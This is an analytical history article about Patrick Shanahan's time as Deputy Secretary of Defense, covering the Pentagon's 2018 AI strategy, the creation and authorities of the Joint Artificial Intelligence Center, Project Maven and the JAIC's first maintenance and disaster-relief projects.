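# Patrick Shanahan as Deputy Secretary of Defense: the 2018 AI strategy and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

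## Who Patrick Shanahan was and why he wanted a central AI office

Patrick Shanahan (born 1962) is an American aerospace executive who served as US Deputy Secretary of Defense from July 2017 and as acting Secretary from January to June 2019. The deputy is the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and its general manager, dealing mostly with budgets, weapons programs and disputes among the armed services over both, while the Secretary handles the President, allies and wars. As deputy, Shanahan approved the Department of Defense's first AI strategy in June 2018 and ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), an office meant to speed up and coordinate military use of AI.

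Shanahan joined Boeing as a mechanical engineer in 1986 and spent about thirty years there before becoming Deputy Secretary. He ran its missile-defense and military helicopter businesses, took charge of the troubled 787 Dreamliner in 2007, became known as "Mr. Fix-it", and by 2016 headed supply chain and operations for the whole company. The Senate confirmed him as deputy by 92 votes to 7. He became acting Secretary when Jim Mattis left at the end of 2018. The White House announced in May 2019 that President Trump would nominate him for the permanent post, but he withdrew on 18 June and left the Department within a week.

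Another Shanahan, Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, had a large part in the same events and was the JAIC's first director. The two men's statements are easy to mix up because they sometimes spoke days apart to much the same people. Jack Shanahan (2019) told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 12 March 2019 that he had been director for "a little over two months". On 14 March, Patrick Shanahan, by then acting Secretary, gave the full committee his budget statement.

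### Hundreds of projects and one controversy

The idea of a central AI office predated Patrick Shanahan's time at the Pentagon. In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers from business, universities and nonprofits, recommended "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research, according to GovAI's short research note *JAIC*. The Board's chairman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was still pressing for it on 17 April 2018, at the House Armed Services Committee hearing published as *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019). Schmidt said the AI center had gained the most traction of the Board's fourteen or so recommendations, and he wanted one or more universities involved in it.

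By then Mattis was in favor too. He told the same committee on 12 April that he was considering a joint office to pull the Department's AI efforts together, as Military Times reported in *Pentagon developing artificial intelligence center* (2018). The Department seems to have learned only recently how many efforts it had. "I was told that we have 592 separate AI-related projects," Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, said at the 17 April hearing, as quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk. A contractor whose company had audited the Department's AI work said in MeriTalk that summer that the Department had believed it had 38 AI programs before the auditors found 593. A contractor has reasons to favor a dramatic number, and Griffin was counting anything with some form of AI in it, so a stricter definition would shrink the total. Still, officials whose count could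 be off by a factor of fifteen could not have known which projects duplicated one another.

The best known of these projects was Maven. Bob Work, Patrick Shanahan's predecessor as deputy, founded it on 26 April 2017 with the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. Drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Work ordered a small team to label footage, build or buy algorithms to detect and classify objects in it, find computing power, and fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. The team began with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and at first looked for 38 classes of objects, according to an official Department of Defense account. Work also told it to consolidate the other AI initiatives in defense intelligence. So the department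 already had a kind of central AI office, run by Jack Shanahan, but only for intelligence.

Google joined Maven in September 2017 under a contract that let the Department use the company's AI tools on drone footage. News of the contract came out in March 2018. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) recounts that about 4,000 employees signed a letter declaring that "Google should not be in the business of war", and a dozen resigned. The Intercept (2019) reported that management played the work down as "only" a $9 million project, but leaks then showed that executives hoped for $250 million a year. On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

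The employees worried that software for sorting video would end up choosing targets for lethal strikes. Work told Breaking Defense, in *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO*, that better analysis could also save lives, by stopping terrorists before they attacked or by preventing strikes that would hit bystanders. He added that Google was working with parts of the Chinese government on AI. Both sides could be right about what the software might do, since detecting a truck or a person can lead an officer either to fire or to hold fire.

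### The argument of April 2018

Patrick Shanahan's work on AI began with cloud computing. On 13 September 2017, eight weeks into the job, he issued a memo called "Accelerating Cloud Adoption", which set up a steering group to buy commercial cloud services for the Department. These services let many offices rent storage and processing power from a shared provider instead of running their own machines. MeriTalk noted that the memo mentioned his recent trips to Seattle and Palo Alto. After the purchase, selected offices were to move to the cloud and use its machine-learning tools, according to FedScoop. He called cloud adoption "not the end, but a beginning" in Defense One's *Pentagon* (2017), an article he wrote that November to appeal to technology companies.

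Shanahan ended the September 2017 memo by telling all offices to help "make rapid enterprise-wide cloud adoption a reality", a line Nextgov quoted. In the June 2018 memo that created the JAIC, he used the same sentence with "AI" in place of "cloud".

Shanahan explained the link most fully on 24 April 2018, at a meeting with journalists (transcript in Defense Writers Group, 2018). When a reporter asked about the AI center that Griffin had mentioned the week before, Shanahan asked if he could "steer" the question and first talked about the cloud for several minutes.

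Shanahan said that AI needs data stored where developers can reach it. He thought AI and machine learning could "change the world" in a way that moving everybody to the cloud would not by itself, but that without a shared environment "we will go slow". The Department planned to provide that environment through a contract called Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI). He described an initial two years with one company, followed by options for five more years and then three, covering less than 20 percent of the cloud-like capacity the Department needed. Offices could move onto it only if they showed that they would retire their old systems. Business records would go first, because a mistake there would expose procurement data, which "is not a national secret". The intelligence agencies would follow once others had found the security holes.

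Shanahan told reporters who doubted that rival clouds would ever work together that he expected cloud computing to settle on standards, as Boeing's industry had. In 1990, he said, it was heresy to suggest designing an airplane on a computer, and when engineers tried it "none of the pieces connected". The pieces did connect once the industry settled on standards.

Shanahan was already convinced that machine learning worked. He saw the difficulty as connecting machine learning projects across an organization of more than three million people, so "the center of excellence is really about stopping pet projects", he said. He wanted scale, by which he meant enough shared data, and enough people able to write algorithms and connect them, for one office's work to be useful to another.

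The new center would start with basic tasks rather than "the most vexing problems", so that its staff could develop basic skills. His example was the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes the military's supplies. "It probably won't surprise you that we don't always order the right things," he said. The example is sensible because orders leave records, later demand shows whether a forecast was right, and a better forecast means fewer unused parts. The center would take on harder problems as skills grew and more data reached the cloud, a sequence he summed up as "crawl, walk, run". The first stage also had to save money. "Day one, we start giving money back to the partner," he said, meaning whichever agency had the problem.

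Shanahan wanted the center set up within six months. Griffin looked after the plan until Dana Deasy, a former chief information officer of JPMorgan Chase, became the Pentagon's chief information officer in May. Defense Daily's *Defense Department Plans Dedicated AI Development Center Within Six Months* reported that Shanahan saw AI as the key to saving billions of dollars. But when a reporter pressed him on whether efficiencies, including AI, could yield the $25 billion that a congressional proposal implied, he said he did not know "what the final number will be".

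### How well the argument holds

Jack Shanahan agreed about the cloud. In 2019 he told an audience in Washington that there was no "true impact at scale with AI" without an enterprise cloud, according to Defense One's *Without JEDI, Pentagon's AI Efforts May Be Hindered*. But by then two bid protests and a lawsuit from Oracle had frozen the JEDI award, and the JAIC's own plans for a cloud foundation were waiting on that award. The sequence Patrick Shanahan chose made everything else depend on one very large contract, so losing bidders could delay all of it. Maven had given analysts algorithms without a Department-wide cloud, so the cloud seems much more necessary for spreading AI widely than for getting started.

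Moving data also does not make it usable. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, told Breaking Defense that the military did not keep all the surveillance data it collected, and often stored what it did keep in formats that machine learning could not easily use. Schmidt complained of data sitting in systems whose programmers had died. Work had put labeling first among Maven's tasks. In his April account, Patrick Shanahan put hosting the data first and barely mentioned cleaning and labeling it.

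On pet projects, Griffin was more cautious than his superior, Patrick Shanahan. Griffin told members of Congress that some of the 592 projects made no sense inside a center, and that he wanted small ones near completion to reach prototyping without getting tied up in the larger effort, Military Times reported. Shanahan said he did not want to stop innovation, but he offered no way to tell pet projects from promising experiments, which can look alike from headquarters.

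Work on easy problems surely builds some of the skills needed for hard ones. A team that forecasts demand for spare parts learns how to extract data from old systems, get software approved for a military network, and keep programmers from leaving. But a supply forecast draws on fairly orderly records, no enemy is trying to spoil it, and a mistake costs money. Software that picks out vehicles in drone video needs people to label images by hand, has to cope with an adversary who hides, and can contribute to the death of the wrong person. Years of good inventory forecasts would give a team very little practice in testing that kind of software.

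Maven is a counterexample, because Work started it on a battlefield problem and its tools were in use against ISIS within a year. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called its early success "frankly incredible". Maven had advantages, though, because commercial firms were already good at recognizing objects in images, and the team kept to a short list of objects and reported directly to the deputy secretary. One project can't settle the question, but Maven suggests that a narrow task and a user who badly wants the result matter more than an easy subject. Patrick Shanahan did not keep strictly to his own order either, since he named Maven as the center's first major initiative in the June memo.

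Whether the promise of savings from day one holds depends on which day counts as the first, because the cloud, the data preparation and the staff must be paid for before any algorithm runs. Choosing projects by this rule also favors problems with identifiable costs. Earlier in the same meeting, Shanahan had said that AI's use in intelligence was to help people make better decisions with large volumes of information, a benefit that seldom appears in cash flow.

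The savings rule is also hard to reconcile with Shanahan's views on failure. At the 17 April hearing, Griffin quoted him as saying that "innovation is messy" and that the Department would have to "get comfortable with people making mistakes". A week later, Shanahan told the reporters that the way to learn from prototypes was to give them to soldiers and "watch them fail". A project that owes its partner money on the first day has little room for failure. The most charitable reading is that he wanted people to fail early and in the back office, where mistakes do less damage, and he said something similar about the cloud.

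Patrick Shanahan also disagreed with his own advisers about what was slowing the Department down. Schmidt told the House committee that the military had "fantastic people who are trapped in a very bad system", and blamed procurement rules that fix a program's specification before anyone has built anything. Griffin said he strongly agreed. Shanahan granted that there was red tape to cut, but he had not found that the acquisition process was keeping the Department from performing better. If Schmidt and Griffin were right, a new center would face the same procurement rules as the 592 projects before it.

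In April 2018, Shanahan discussed AI suppliers in terms of competition, saying he wanted "a broad, strong technical base" and several firms bidding. He did not discuss what would happen if a leading firm declined to take part, although Google's employees had already sent their letter. In his budget testimony of 14 March 2019, *Written Statement for the Record* (2019), he complained that some American companies had "voiced ethical qualms" about developing advanced technology with the Department and had ended relationships with it, "often while continuing to work with China". He repeated the passage in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2019) to the House committee on 26 March. He did not name Google or AI, but the description closely fits Maven.

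Google has since returned to military work. It dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Around a thousand people signed a protest letter this time, but management kept the contract.

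## The 2018 strategy, the June memo and the powers of the JAIC

In June 2018 Patrick Shanahan approved the Department's AI strategy, and on 27 June he issued a memorandum creating the JAIC, the central office he had argued for, to carry out the strategy's aims. The Department sent the strategy to Congress as a classified annex to the National Defense Strategy, which sets out the Secretary's military priorities. It released an unclassified summary on 12 February 2019, the day after President Trump signed an executive order on AI. Until then, outsiders could read the memorandum but had no public version of the strategy.

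### What the strategy proposed

The published summary is dated 2018, the year of the strategy, rather than the year it was released. In it the Department of Defense (2018) defined AI as the ability of machines to do things that normally take human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns or making predictions. Its main argument for moving quickly was that Chinese and Russian military spending on AI threatened to erode American advantages. If the United States held back, the Department expected obsolete weapons, weaker alliances, reduced access to markets and a lower standard of living. It did not explain how slow adoption of military software would lower the standard of living, and it gave no estimate of how far ahead or behind the country was. Sam Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military at CNA, told Breaking Defense that Russia spent only a small fraction of what the United States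 or China spent on AI, so the argument depends mostly on China.

Under the plan, the JAIC would start with pilot projects. It would choose a problem, form a team from its own staff and specialists on loan from the services, and build a prototype with a company or a university. Users would try the prototype early, and the services would then spread whatever worked. The Department named four initial uses: helping commanders understand a situation, making equipment safer to operate, predicting when parts would fail, and cutting repetitive office work.

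Each pilot was also supposed to add to a "common foundation" that later pilots could use, made up of shared data, reusable tools, standards and computing services in the cloud and on equipment in the field. The Department expected the most important uses of AI to come from people at the "forward edge", far from headquarters and laboratories. A squadron with an idea for predicting engine failures, for example, would be able to use the shared data storage and tools instead of building its own. This support for local ideas fits a little awkwardly with Patrick Shanahan's wish, two months earlier, to stop pet projects.

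The Department also promised separate courses for senior leaders, project managers and technical staff, and faster hiring of data and machine learning engineers. It offered academics stable, long-term funding so that they would stay in universities and train the next generation. Companies would get a single online portal listing contacts and topics of interest, and the Department would contribute data and research to open-source projects. Another chapter covered ethics and safety. The summary has no budget, timetable or measures of success.

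### What the memo ordered

In the memo, Patrick Shanahan put the JAIC under Dana Deasy, the new Chief Information Officer, who was also managing the JEDI cloud contract. This followed from Shanahan's view that AI depended on the cloud. It also put a layer of management between the JAIC and the deputy secretary.

The fullest public account of the memo is a post by the law firm Covington on its blog, Inside Government Contracts (2018). Shanahan gave the JAIC four tasks. It was to launch National Mission Initiatives, large projects on urgent problems shared by several services. It was also to build the common foundation, work with industry, universities, allies and the rest of the government, and help the Secretary's office write rules and standards for developing AI. The published strategy added a smaller type of project, the Component Mission Initiative, which a single service or agency would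 run with the JAIC's help.

"Speed and security are of the essence," Shanahan wrote, as quoted in Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018). Deasy had 30 days to propose the first initiatives, a staffing plan and budgets for fiscal years 2018 and 2019. The initiatives were to start "within the next 90 days". Breaking Defense counted the 90 days from the memo, which gives a deadline in late September, but counting from Deasy's report gives late October. Apart from Maven, which was already running and which the memo transferred to the JAIC, the first initiatives began in fiscal year 2019, which started on 1 October 2018. The JAIC therefore missed the September deadline but may have met the October one.

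### Which projects the $15 million rule caught

Patrick Shanahan's one firm requirement for the rest of the Department was that the services and agencies coordinate with the JAIC "each AI initiative that totals more than $15 million annually". *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), a study by the nonprofit research organization RAND, quotes this wording from the memo. For new projects below that threshold, he only "highly encouraged" offices to work with the JAIC. The JAIC's director was to keep an account of AI initiatives across the Department, and the threshold was to be reviewed every year.

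The rule applied only to projects that spent more than $15 million a year. Google's work on Maven, if treated as a project of its own, would have been exempt at the contract's initial $9 million and at the $15 million Google expected it to reach. It would have been covered at the $250 million a year that executives hoped for. A project costing $40 million spread evenly over four years would have been exempt, at $10 million a year.

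Most small projects fell far below the $15 million threshold. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), the record of a hearing on 12 March 2019, contains two examples from Jack Shanahan. He expected the JAIC to spend about $30 million on six to ten Component Mission Initiatives in fiscal year 2020. That is $3 million to $5 million each, so none would cross the threshold unless its service added more than $10 million. He also imagined a $200,000 research project at the University of Michigan that might be exactly what the Department needed, and asked whether anyone at the center would know about it. The $15 million rule did not require anyone to tell the center about a project that small.

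The memo is harder to apply when AI is part of a larger program. Suppose a service spends $100 million a year upgrading a radar, including $5 million on machine learning. The memo's wording leaves unclear whether this is a $100 million AI initiative, a $5 million one or not an AI initiative at all. Tarraf and colleagues could not determine who in the Department decided such questions, or whether different offices decided them the same way. What counts as AI also changes over time. Peter Highnam, deputy director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), told the senators that the rules inside tax software would have counted as AI forty years ago and are now "just computer science".

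Jack Shanahan told the hearing that 511 projects had AI as their main focus in fiscal year 2018, fewer than the 592 that Griffin counted as having any AI in them. Neither the number of the 511 that cost more than $15 million nor the Department's total spending on AI is public. Jack Shanahan said the acting Secretary, presumably Patrick Shanahan, had classified the total.

### What coordination meant

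Early reports greatly overstated the JAIC's powers. Breaking Defense wrote that it would have "oversight over almost all" AI work in the services and agencies, though it added that smaller projects would stay under their owners' authority. Futurism said the center would house the Department's roughly 600 AI projects.

Jack Shanahan (2019) corrected this in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his written statement for the March hearing. Coordination meant getting the larger projects to use common tools, look after their data, test their systems properly and share what they learned. The JAIC would not control the money for the services' projects or how the services carried them out. He expected the JAIC to have a greater role later, "when properly resourced".

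More than eight months after the memo, the services' coordination of their larger projects with the JAIC was still mostly a plan. When Senator Martin Heinrich asked about it, Jack Shanahan replied that the arrangement was "not fully in place yet". He wanted to find out what the projects were for and what they cost, "not to threaten somebody's budget". He planned to attract the services by offering them funding, data and ready-made tools.

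One advantage of this approach is that a service that can refuse a shared tool will take it only if it is useful. Larry Lewis of CNA approved of the memo partly because it was "not an overly centralized process". But the approach depends on offices wanting help, and an office with its own money had no particular reason to stop a project that duplicated someone else's. Patrick Shanahan had set out to reduce this kind of duplication.

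### Staff, money and the law

For its first six months the JAIC had no director, only a deputy director and a small staff, mostly officers lent by their services for six months at a time. Jack Shanahan, who came from running Maven, took over around the turn of the year. By the March hearing he had 30 people, hardly enough to look closely at 511 projects while starting their own. He expected more than 50 within five months, but the JAIC would have no permanent posts until fiscal year 2020, when it was due to have 75.

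The reported budgets differ because they count different things. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by GAO, the congressional audit office, puts the JAIC's budget at $89 million for fiscal year 2019, $242.5 million for 2020 and $278.2 million for 2021. The $268 million that Jack Shanahan gave the Senate for 2020 was the Department's request, so the JAIC apparently got about a tenth less than it asked for. The Department also listed $208.8 million for the JAIC that year in a single line of its budget papers. The other $59 million of the request was presumably under other headings, such as running costs.

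Two larger figures also circulated. The Department's 2020 request of $927 million for AI covered the JAIC, Maven ($250 million) and DARPA's research ($409 million), so Maven still had its own funding almost a year after the memo transferred it. Futurism's figure of $1.7 billion was a multi-year estimate from a June 2018 request to Congress. The JAIC's actual budgets for its first three full years totaled about $610 million.

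Seven weeks after the memo, Section 238 of the defense act of 13 August 2018 required the Secretary to name one senior official to coordinate developing AI and putting it into use. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020), the act also called for a definition of AI for use within the Department and a detailed strategic plan. Jack Shanahan said the JAIC had borrowed from the section's language to define its own role. The Department did not name the official until October 2019. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* reported that David Norquist, by then deputy secretary, chose the JAIC's director. The director could still only give guidance to the services.

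Patrick Shanahan wrote in the memo that Michael Griffin's research office would "continue to promote development of new AI technologies", and Lewis said at the time that the office's relation to the JAIC was unclear. By March 2019 the two offices had agreed that Griffin's side, which included DARPA, would do long-range research and the JAIC would put existing technology into use. Highnam was pleased to have someone take over the engineering and upkeep that follow research, but Jack Shanahan said they had not yet picked any programs to hand over. The agreement placed a boundary between the two offices at about the point where the strategy had promised to dissolve the "traditional sharp division between research and operations".

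### RAND's assessment

Section 238 also required a study of the Department's position in AI, and in December 2018 Jack Shanahan asked RAND to carry it out. Tarraf and colleagues interviewed 59 people in the Department, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine academics. They added six historical case studies and a review of AI spending, which is not public. They assessed the Department's organization, data, talent, openness to innovation, and ability to develop and adopt AI.

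*The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2019, found that the Department had "failed to provide the JAIC with visibility, authorities, and resource commitments", which made success "exceedingly difficult". The lack of visibility meant that people did not know what the JAIC was for, and the report suggested that the Department might not know either. Some interviewees wanted a central source of information and good practice, others wanted a unit to carry out a few specific tasks, and others wanted an agency that answered directly to the Secretary or the deputy.

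RAND found that the JAIC could catalog projects but could not direct money to them or stop them. In March, Jack Shanahan had told Heinrich that he believed he had the authorities he needed. The two statements are compatible because Heinrich was asking about the JAIC's ability to learn what the services were doing, while RAND was considering its power to change their work.

The complaint about resources concerned how long the money would last. RAND said it had no basis for judging the amount. The Department's budget papers for 2020 support the complaint. They show a budget line with $208.8 million for the JAIC that year, but only $34.1 million projected for each of the next four. The JAIC received far more than that in 2021, but nobody could have hired staff or planned a five-year program based on the published projection.

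Tarraf and colleagues also found that the strategy had no baselines or metrics, so nobody could tell whether the Department was making progress. They thought the mission of scaling AI across the Department was too vague to plan around, and recommended a five-year road map with yearly goals. The first goals should focus on business uses such as finance and personnel, where commercial products already existed. This supports Patrick Shanahan's preference for starting with basic tasks, as does a remark from their industry interviews that companies often fail with AI by launching isolated pet projects.

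They offered two remedies for the JAIC's lack of authority. Congress could give the JAIC power over the services' AI budgets and staff, although Congress had recently been giving the services more power over procurement. Or each service could strengthen its own AI office and send a representative to a council chaired by the JAIC's director. In both cases, the director would make his case to the deputy secretary's management forum at least once a year.

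Breaking Defense advised some caution about RAND's recommendation of a stronger JAIC, because the JAIC's director had commissioned the study. The argument for central control also relied heavily on interviews with companies, whose chief executives can overrule their divisions more easily than a deputy secretary can overrule the Navy. RAND acknowledged that the Department was more like a conglomerate than a single firm. The evidence for the problems RAND described is stronger than the evidence for its remedy, because auditors with no stake in the JAIC's power found much the same problems. In June 2020 the Inspector General reported that the JAIC had taken few steps toward rules and standards for AI and still needed a process to count AI projects accurately. GAO examined nine of the Department's AI strategies and plans in 2022 and found that none fully described the resources required. The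 JAIC had sent Congress a first inventory of AI projects in April 2021, almost three years after Patrick Shanahan told it to keep one, and that inventory left out classified work.

Deasy called RAND's report a "thorough and thoughtful critique". In response to the Inspector General, his office agreed to a central list of AI projects and to regular reviews of the whole portfolio, which RAND had also recommended.

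### From the JAIC to its successor

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, Congress removed the layer between the JAIC and the deputy secretary by having the JAIC's director report directly to the deputy for two years. The act also let the JAIC award up to $75 million in new contracts of its own through fiscal year 2025. These powers were weaker than the control over the services' budgets in RAND's first option.

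On 8 December 2021 the deputy secretary ordered a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which would handle AI, data and other digital work and report to the deputy. It began operating in February 2022 and absorbed the JAIC that year. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense has also been called since 2025, issued a new AI strategy that makes this office responsible for the shared technical foundations from a set of priority projects. The projects' leaders must demonstrate progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research, the posts that Patrick Shanahan and Griffin held in 2018.

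## The JAIC's first projects and their results

The JAIC started with two National Mission Initiatives, the large projects it ran itself. One aimed to predict engine trouble in H-60 helicopters, and the other to map wildfires and floods. In *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, his December testimony to a House subcommittee, Deasy (2018) said the early projects would deliver results quickly and test the center's way of working.

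### From problem to common foundation

Each project had to go through the same stages. First, the JAIC and the services would choose a problem and build a prototype, as the strategy had proposed. Integration then meant fitting the prototype into the computers and routines its users already had, because an engine forecast is useful only if it reaches the officer who schedules repairs. Scaling meant taking the tool to more units or other aircraft, and support meant keeping it accurate as engines, sensors and flying conditions changed.

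Each project also had to add something to the common foundation. Deasy explained to the Defense Writers Group (2019) on 25 June 2019 that every AI application needs much the same work: bringing in the data, labeling and cleaning it, writing the algorithm, testing it and releasing it. If the helicopter team built a good tool for cleaning maintenance records, a team working on tanks could use it too.

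These two aims conflict a little, because a team in a hurry writes code for its own users, and making that code general takes longer. Fifteen months later, Deasy said in *DOD CIO Remarks at DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition* that the JAIC was still "laying the groundwork" for its shared development platform. The first teams therefore worked mostly without the platform, which they were helping to build.

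Greg Allen, the JAIC's chief of strategy, said in 2019 that the center looked for projects with military impact, ready-to-use data and near-term relevance, according to ExecutiveGov. The center also favored uses of AI that had already succeeded in business.

### Helicopter engines

The Army, Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command all fly versions of the H-60, best known as the Black Hawk, so one tool might serve all of them. Deasy gave the House subcommittee three more reasons for choosing the H-60: there was enough data to train algorithms, the project would have clear criteria for return on investment, and Mattis had told the services to get more of their aircraft ready to fly. Work began in January 2019, according to the U.S. Army's *AMCOM G-3 partners with JAIC*.

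The team still had to find a problem small enough to solve. Deasy told reporters in June 2019 that goals such as readiness or fixing "some of our weapon systems" were too broad. The team narrowed its work first to the H-60 and then to sand damage to its engines.

Carnegie Mellon University's Auton Lab developed the model with the JAIC. It used engine pressures, temperatures, speeds and many other variables to look for signs that an engine might fail within a few flight hours, according to the university's *Machine Learning Identifies Precursors of Engine Failure* (2021). One such sign is a hot start, when an engine overheats as it starts up. The model estimated the probability of a hot start, according to the JAIC's *Mission Ready*. The 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, an Army unit that flies special operations forces, used the model to plan maintenance and to keep unhealthy engines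 off critical or remote missions. The regiment's crews sometimes shut down their engines partway through a mission and need to be sure they will restart.

The regiment maintains its helicopters so carefully that nearly all of the records described healthy engines, leaving few examples of failure for training the machine learning models. The researchers partly made up for this by building the physics of the engine into the models.

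A model is also harder to use when failures are rare, because its false alarms can outnumber its correct ones. If 10 of every 10,000 starts were hot starts, a model that caught 9 of them but raised a false alarm on 2 percent of the healthy starts would produce about 200 false alarms. Mechanics would inspect about 23 engines for every real problem they found. The JAIC and Carnegie Mellon did not publish the model's actual error rates in their accounts of the project.

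The data were also worse than Deasy had suggested. In written answers published with the Senate Armed Services Committee's March 2019 hearing, Jack Shanahan said that critical items in maintenance data were often missing, wrong or not detailed enough. The services' records were also inconsistent with one another, and experts were correcting them afterward. There may well have been enough data, as Deasy said, but too little that was usable.

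More than a year later, the JAIC was still asking companies for help. In May 2020 it listed three difficulties, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Wants Better Data For Its Predictive Aircraft Maintenance AI* (2020): inaccurate and incomplete records, getting models trained on old data to make predictions in real time, and giving mechanics results they could trust. That December, the JAIC (2020) announced a second tool for the regiment. It reads mechanics' free-text notes and corrects the codes they entered for parts and repairs. Other teams could reuse a tool like this, but it would have been more useful at the start.

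### Why 28 percent was only a potential saving

The most impressive maintenance figures of the period came from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a separate Pentagon office that tests commercial technology for the military. DIU had hired a supplier of airline maintenance software and begun a six-month trial on the E-3 Sentry, a radar plane. At the same Senate hearing, DIU's director, Michael Brown, reported a "potential" 28 percent decrease in unscheduled maintenance across six of the E-3's subsystems, and more than 32 percent across ten subsystems of the C-5, a large cargo plane.

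The trial began by comparing the software's predictions with records of what had happened to the aircraft. This is a sensible first test, because a program that cannot identify past failures is unlikely to predict future ones. But a correct prediction prevents a breakdown only if someone believes the warning, has the part in stock and does the work in time.

In a hypothetical fleet with 100 unplanned repairs a year, the software predicts 28. If mechanics lack the part in eight of those cases and ignore the warning in five more, unplanned repairs fall by only 15 percent. If false alarms also lead them to replace 40 healthy parts, they do more work than before, even though unscheduled maintenance has fallen. Brown's percentages covered only selected subsystems, so the reduction for a whole aircraft would probably be smaller.

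Measuring the software's effect would require using it in some squadrons and not others, then comparing breakdowns, working hours and healthy parts removed. Brown gave no such figures. DIU's estimates also could not show how well the JAIC's own H-60 model worked, because they were for a different model on a different aircraft. DIU planned to work with the JAIC to extend its software to other aircraft and to Army vehicles, beginning with the Bradley.

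### Wildfires and floods

Firefighters often got new maps only once or twice a day, and the maps were often at least eight hours old when they arrived, according to a JAIC post. The center proposed to fly drones with video cameras over the fires. An algorithm would find the burning areas in the video, and other software would plot them on a digital map.

The task resembles Maven's, since both involve finding something in drone video. Deasy said the JAIC was reusing Maven's tools and lessons, though he did not list them. The fire-detection model itself, FireNet, was new and was built by the company CrowdAI. CrowdAI's *Automated Wildfire Mapping* (2020) describes the company as the first AI vendor the JAIC hired. A model trained to recognize trucks cannot recognize flames without new examples, so the JAIC presumably reused Maven's methods for handling video, labeling images and testing software.

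Deasy also hoped that disaster relief, which he called "inspiring," would bring companies and universities into partnership with the Department. Google had decided to leave Maven six months before he spoke, but few engineers would object to work such as mapping fires.

The JAIC had not fielded the wildfire tool when Patrick Shanahan left. In August 2019, the flights over California were still only planned, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's AI Center is Developing Tech that Could Revolutionize Disaster Response* (2019), and ExecutiveGov reported that the National Guard would test the tool within a few months. By 2020, slides from CrowdAI, FireNet's vendor, described it as in use against fires in California and showed members of a National Guard drone unit using it. The slides and the JAIC's post give good reasons to want faster maps, but they include no figures on how much fire the algorithm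 missed or whether crews made better decisions with it.

The best-documented work on floods again came from DIU. In 2018 it ran a contest called xView, in which 100 participants from around the world submitted more than 4,000 entries for identifying objects in overhead images. Brown told the Senate that the best algorithms were 300 percent more accurate than the government's baseline. If that means they scored four times the baseline on a scale that ends at 100 percent, the baseline was at most 25 percent, so the contest produced a large improvement on a weak starting point. The 300 percent figure alone isn't enough to work out how often the best algorithms were right.

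DIU's winning algorithm helped emergency workers find flooded areas and blocked roads after Hurricane Florence struck the Carolinas in September 2018. Brown did not say how much time it saved or how many of its assessments were correct. DIU deserves the credit for this work because the JAIC was barely running then.

The JAIC was working on flooding by August 2019. In September 2020, Secretary of Defense Esper said the center was "enhancing wildfire and flood responses through computer vision technology" (*Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*), but he gave no results.

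### Cyber defense and war with major powers

The JAIC planned its cyber project with US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency to detect intruders on the Department's own networks. Jack Shanahan told the Senate in March 2019 that the software would spot suspicious events, map networks and identify accounts that intruders had taken over. The project was due in fiscal year 2020, but he was starting early. By that August the JAIC was already developing tools for detecting intrusions and monitoring users, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon AI Leader Optimistic About More Money, New Projects in 2020* (2019).

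DIU also reported that its Project VOLTRON, which searches weapons software for flaws, had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in aircraft already in service. Finding a flaw is easier to verify than catching an intruder, because an engineer can check whether the flaw is there.

The warfighting project was meant for conflict with a country such as China or Russia. In March 2019 the JAIC was still defining the problem. By August, Jack Shanahan was saying that the center's biggest project for the coming fiscal year would be "maneuver and fires", roughly the movement of forces and the use of weapons. It covered combining intelligence, commanding land, sea and air forces together, enabling swarms of autonomous systems, and choosing and striking targets faster.

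In September 2020 Deasy said the center's main warfighting product, an "operations cognitive assistant" to help commanders make decisions, was still in development. Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's chief technology officer, told National Defense that autumn that maintenance and disaster relief had been "starter AI projects" whose algorithms "were not that hard". He called joint warfighting the Department's hardest problem. The JAIC had started with basic tasks, as Patrick Shanahan had wanted, but the hard part of those early projects had turned out to be the data.

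### Maven stayed where it was

The JAIC never took over Maven in any ordinary sense, although the June 2018 memo had ordered it to. Deasy told the House in December 2018 that Maven's efforts "will be included" in a JAIC initiative called Perception. In his written statement for a March 2019 hearing, Jack Shanahan said that they "are included," but at the hearing he testified that the center's first two initiatives were predictive maintenance and disaster relief.

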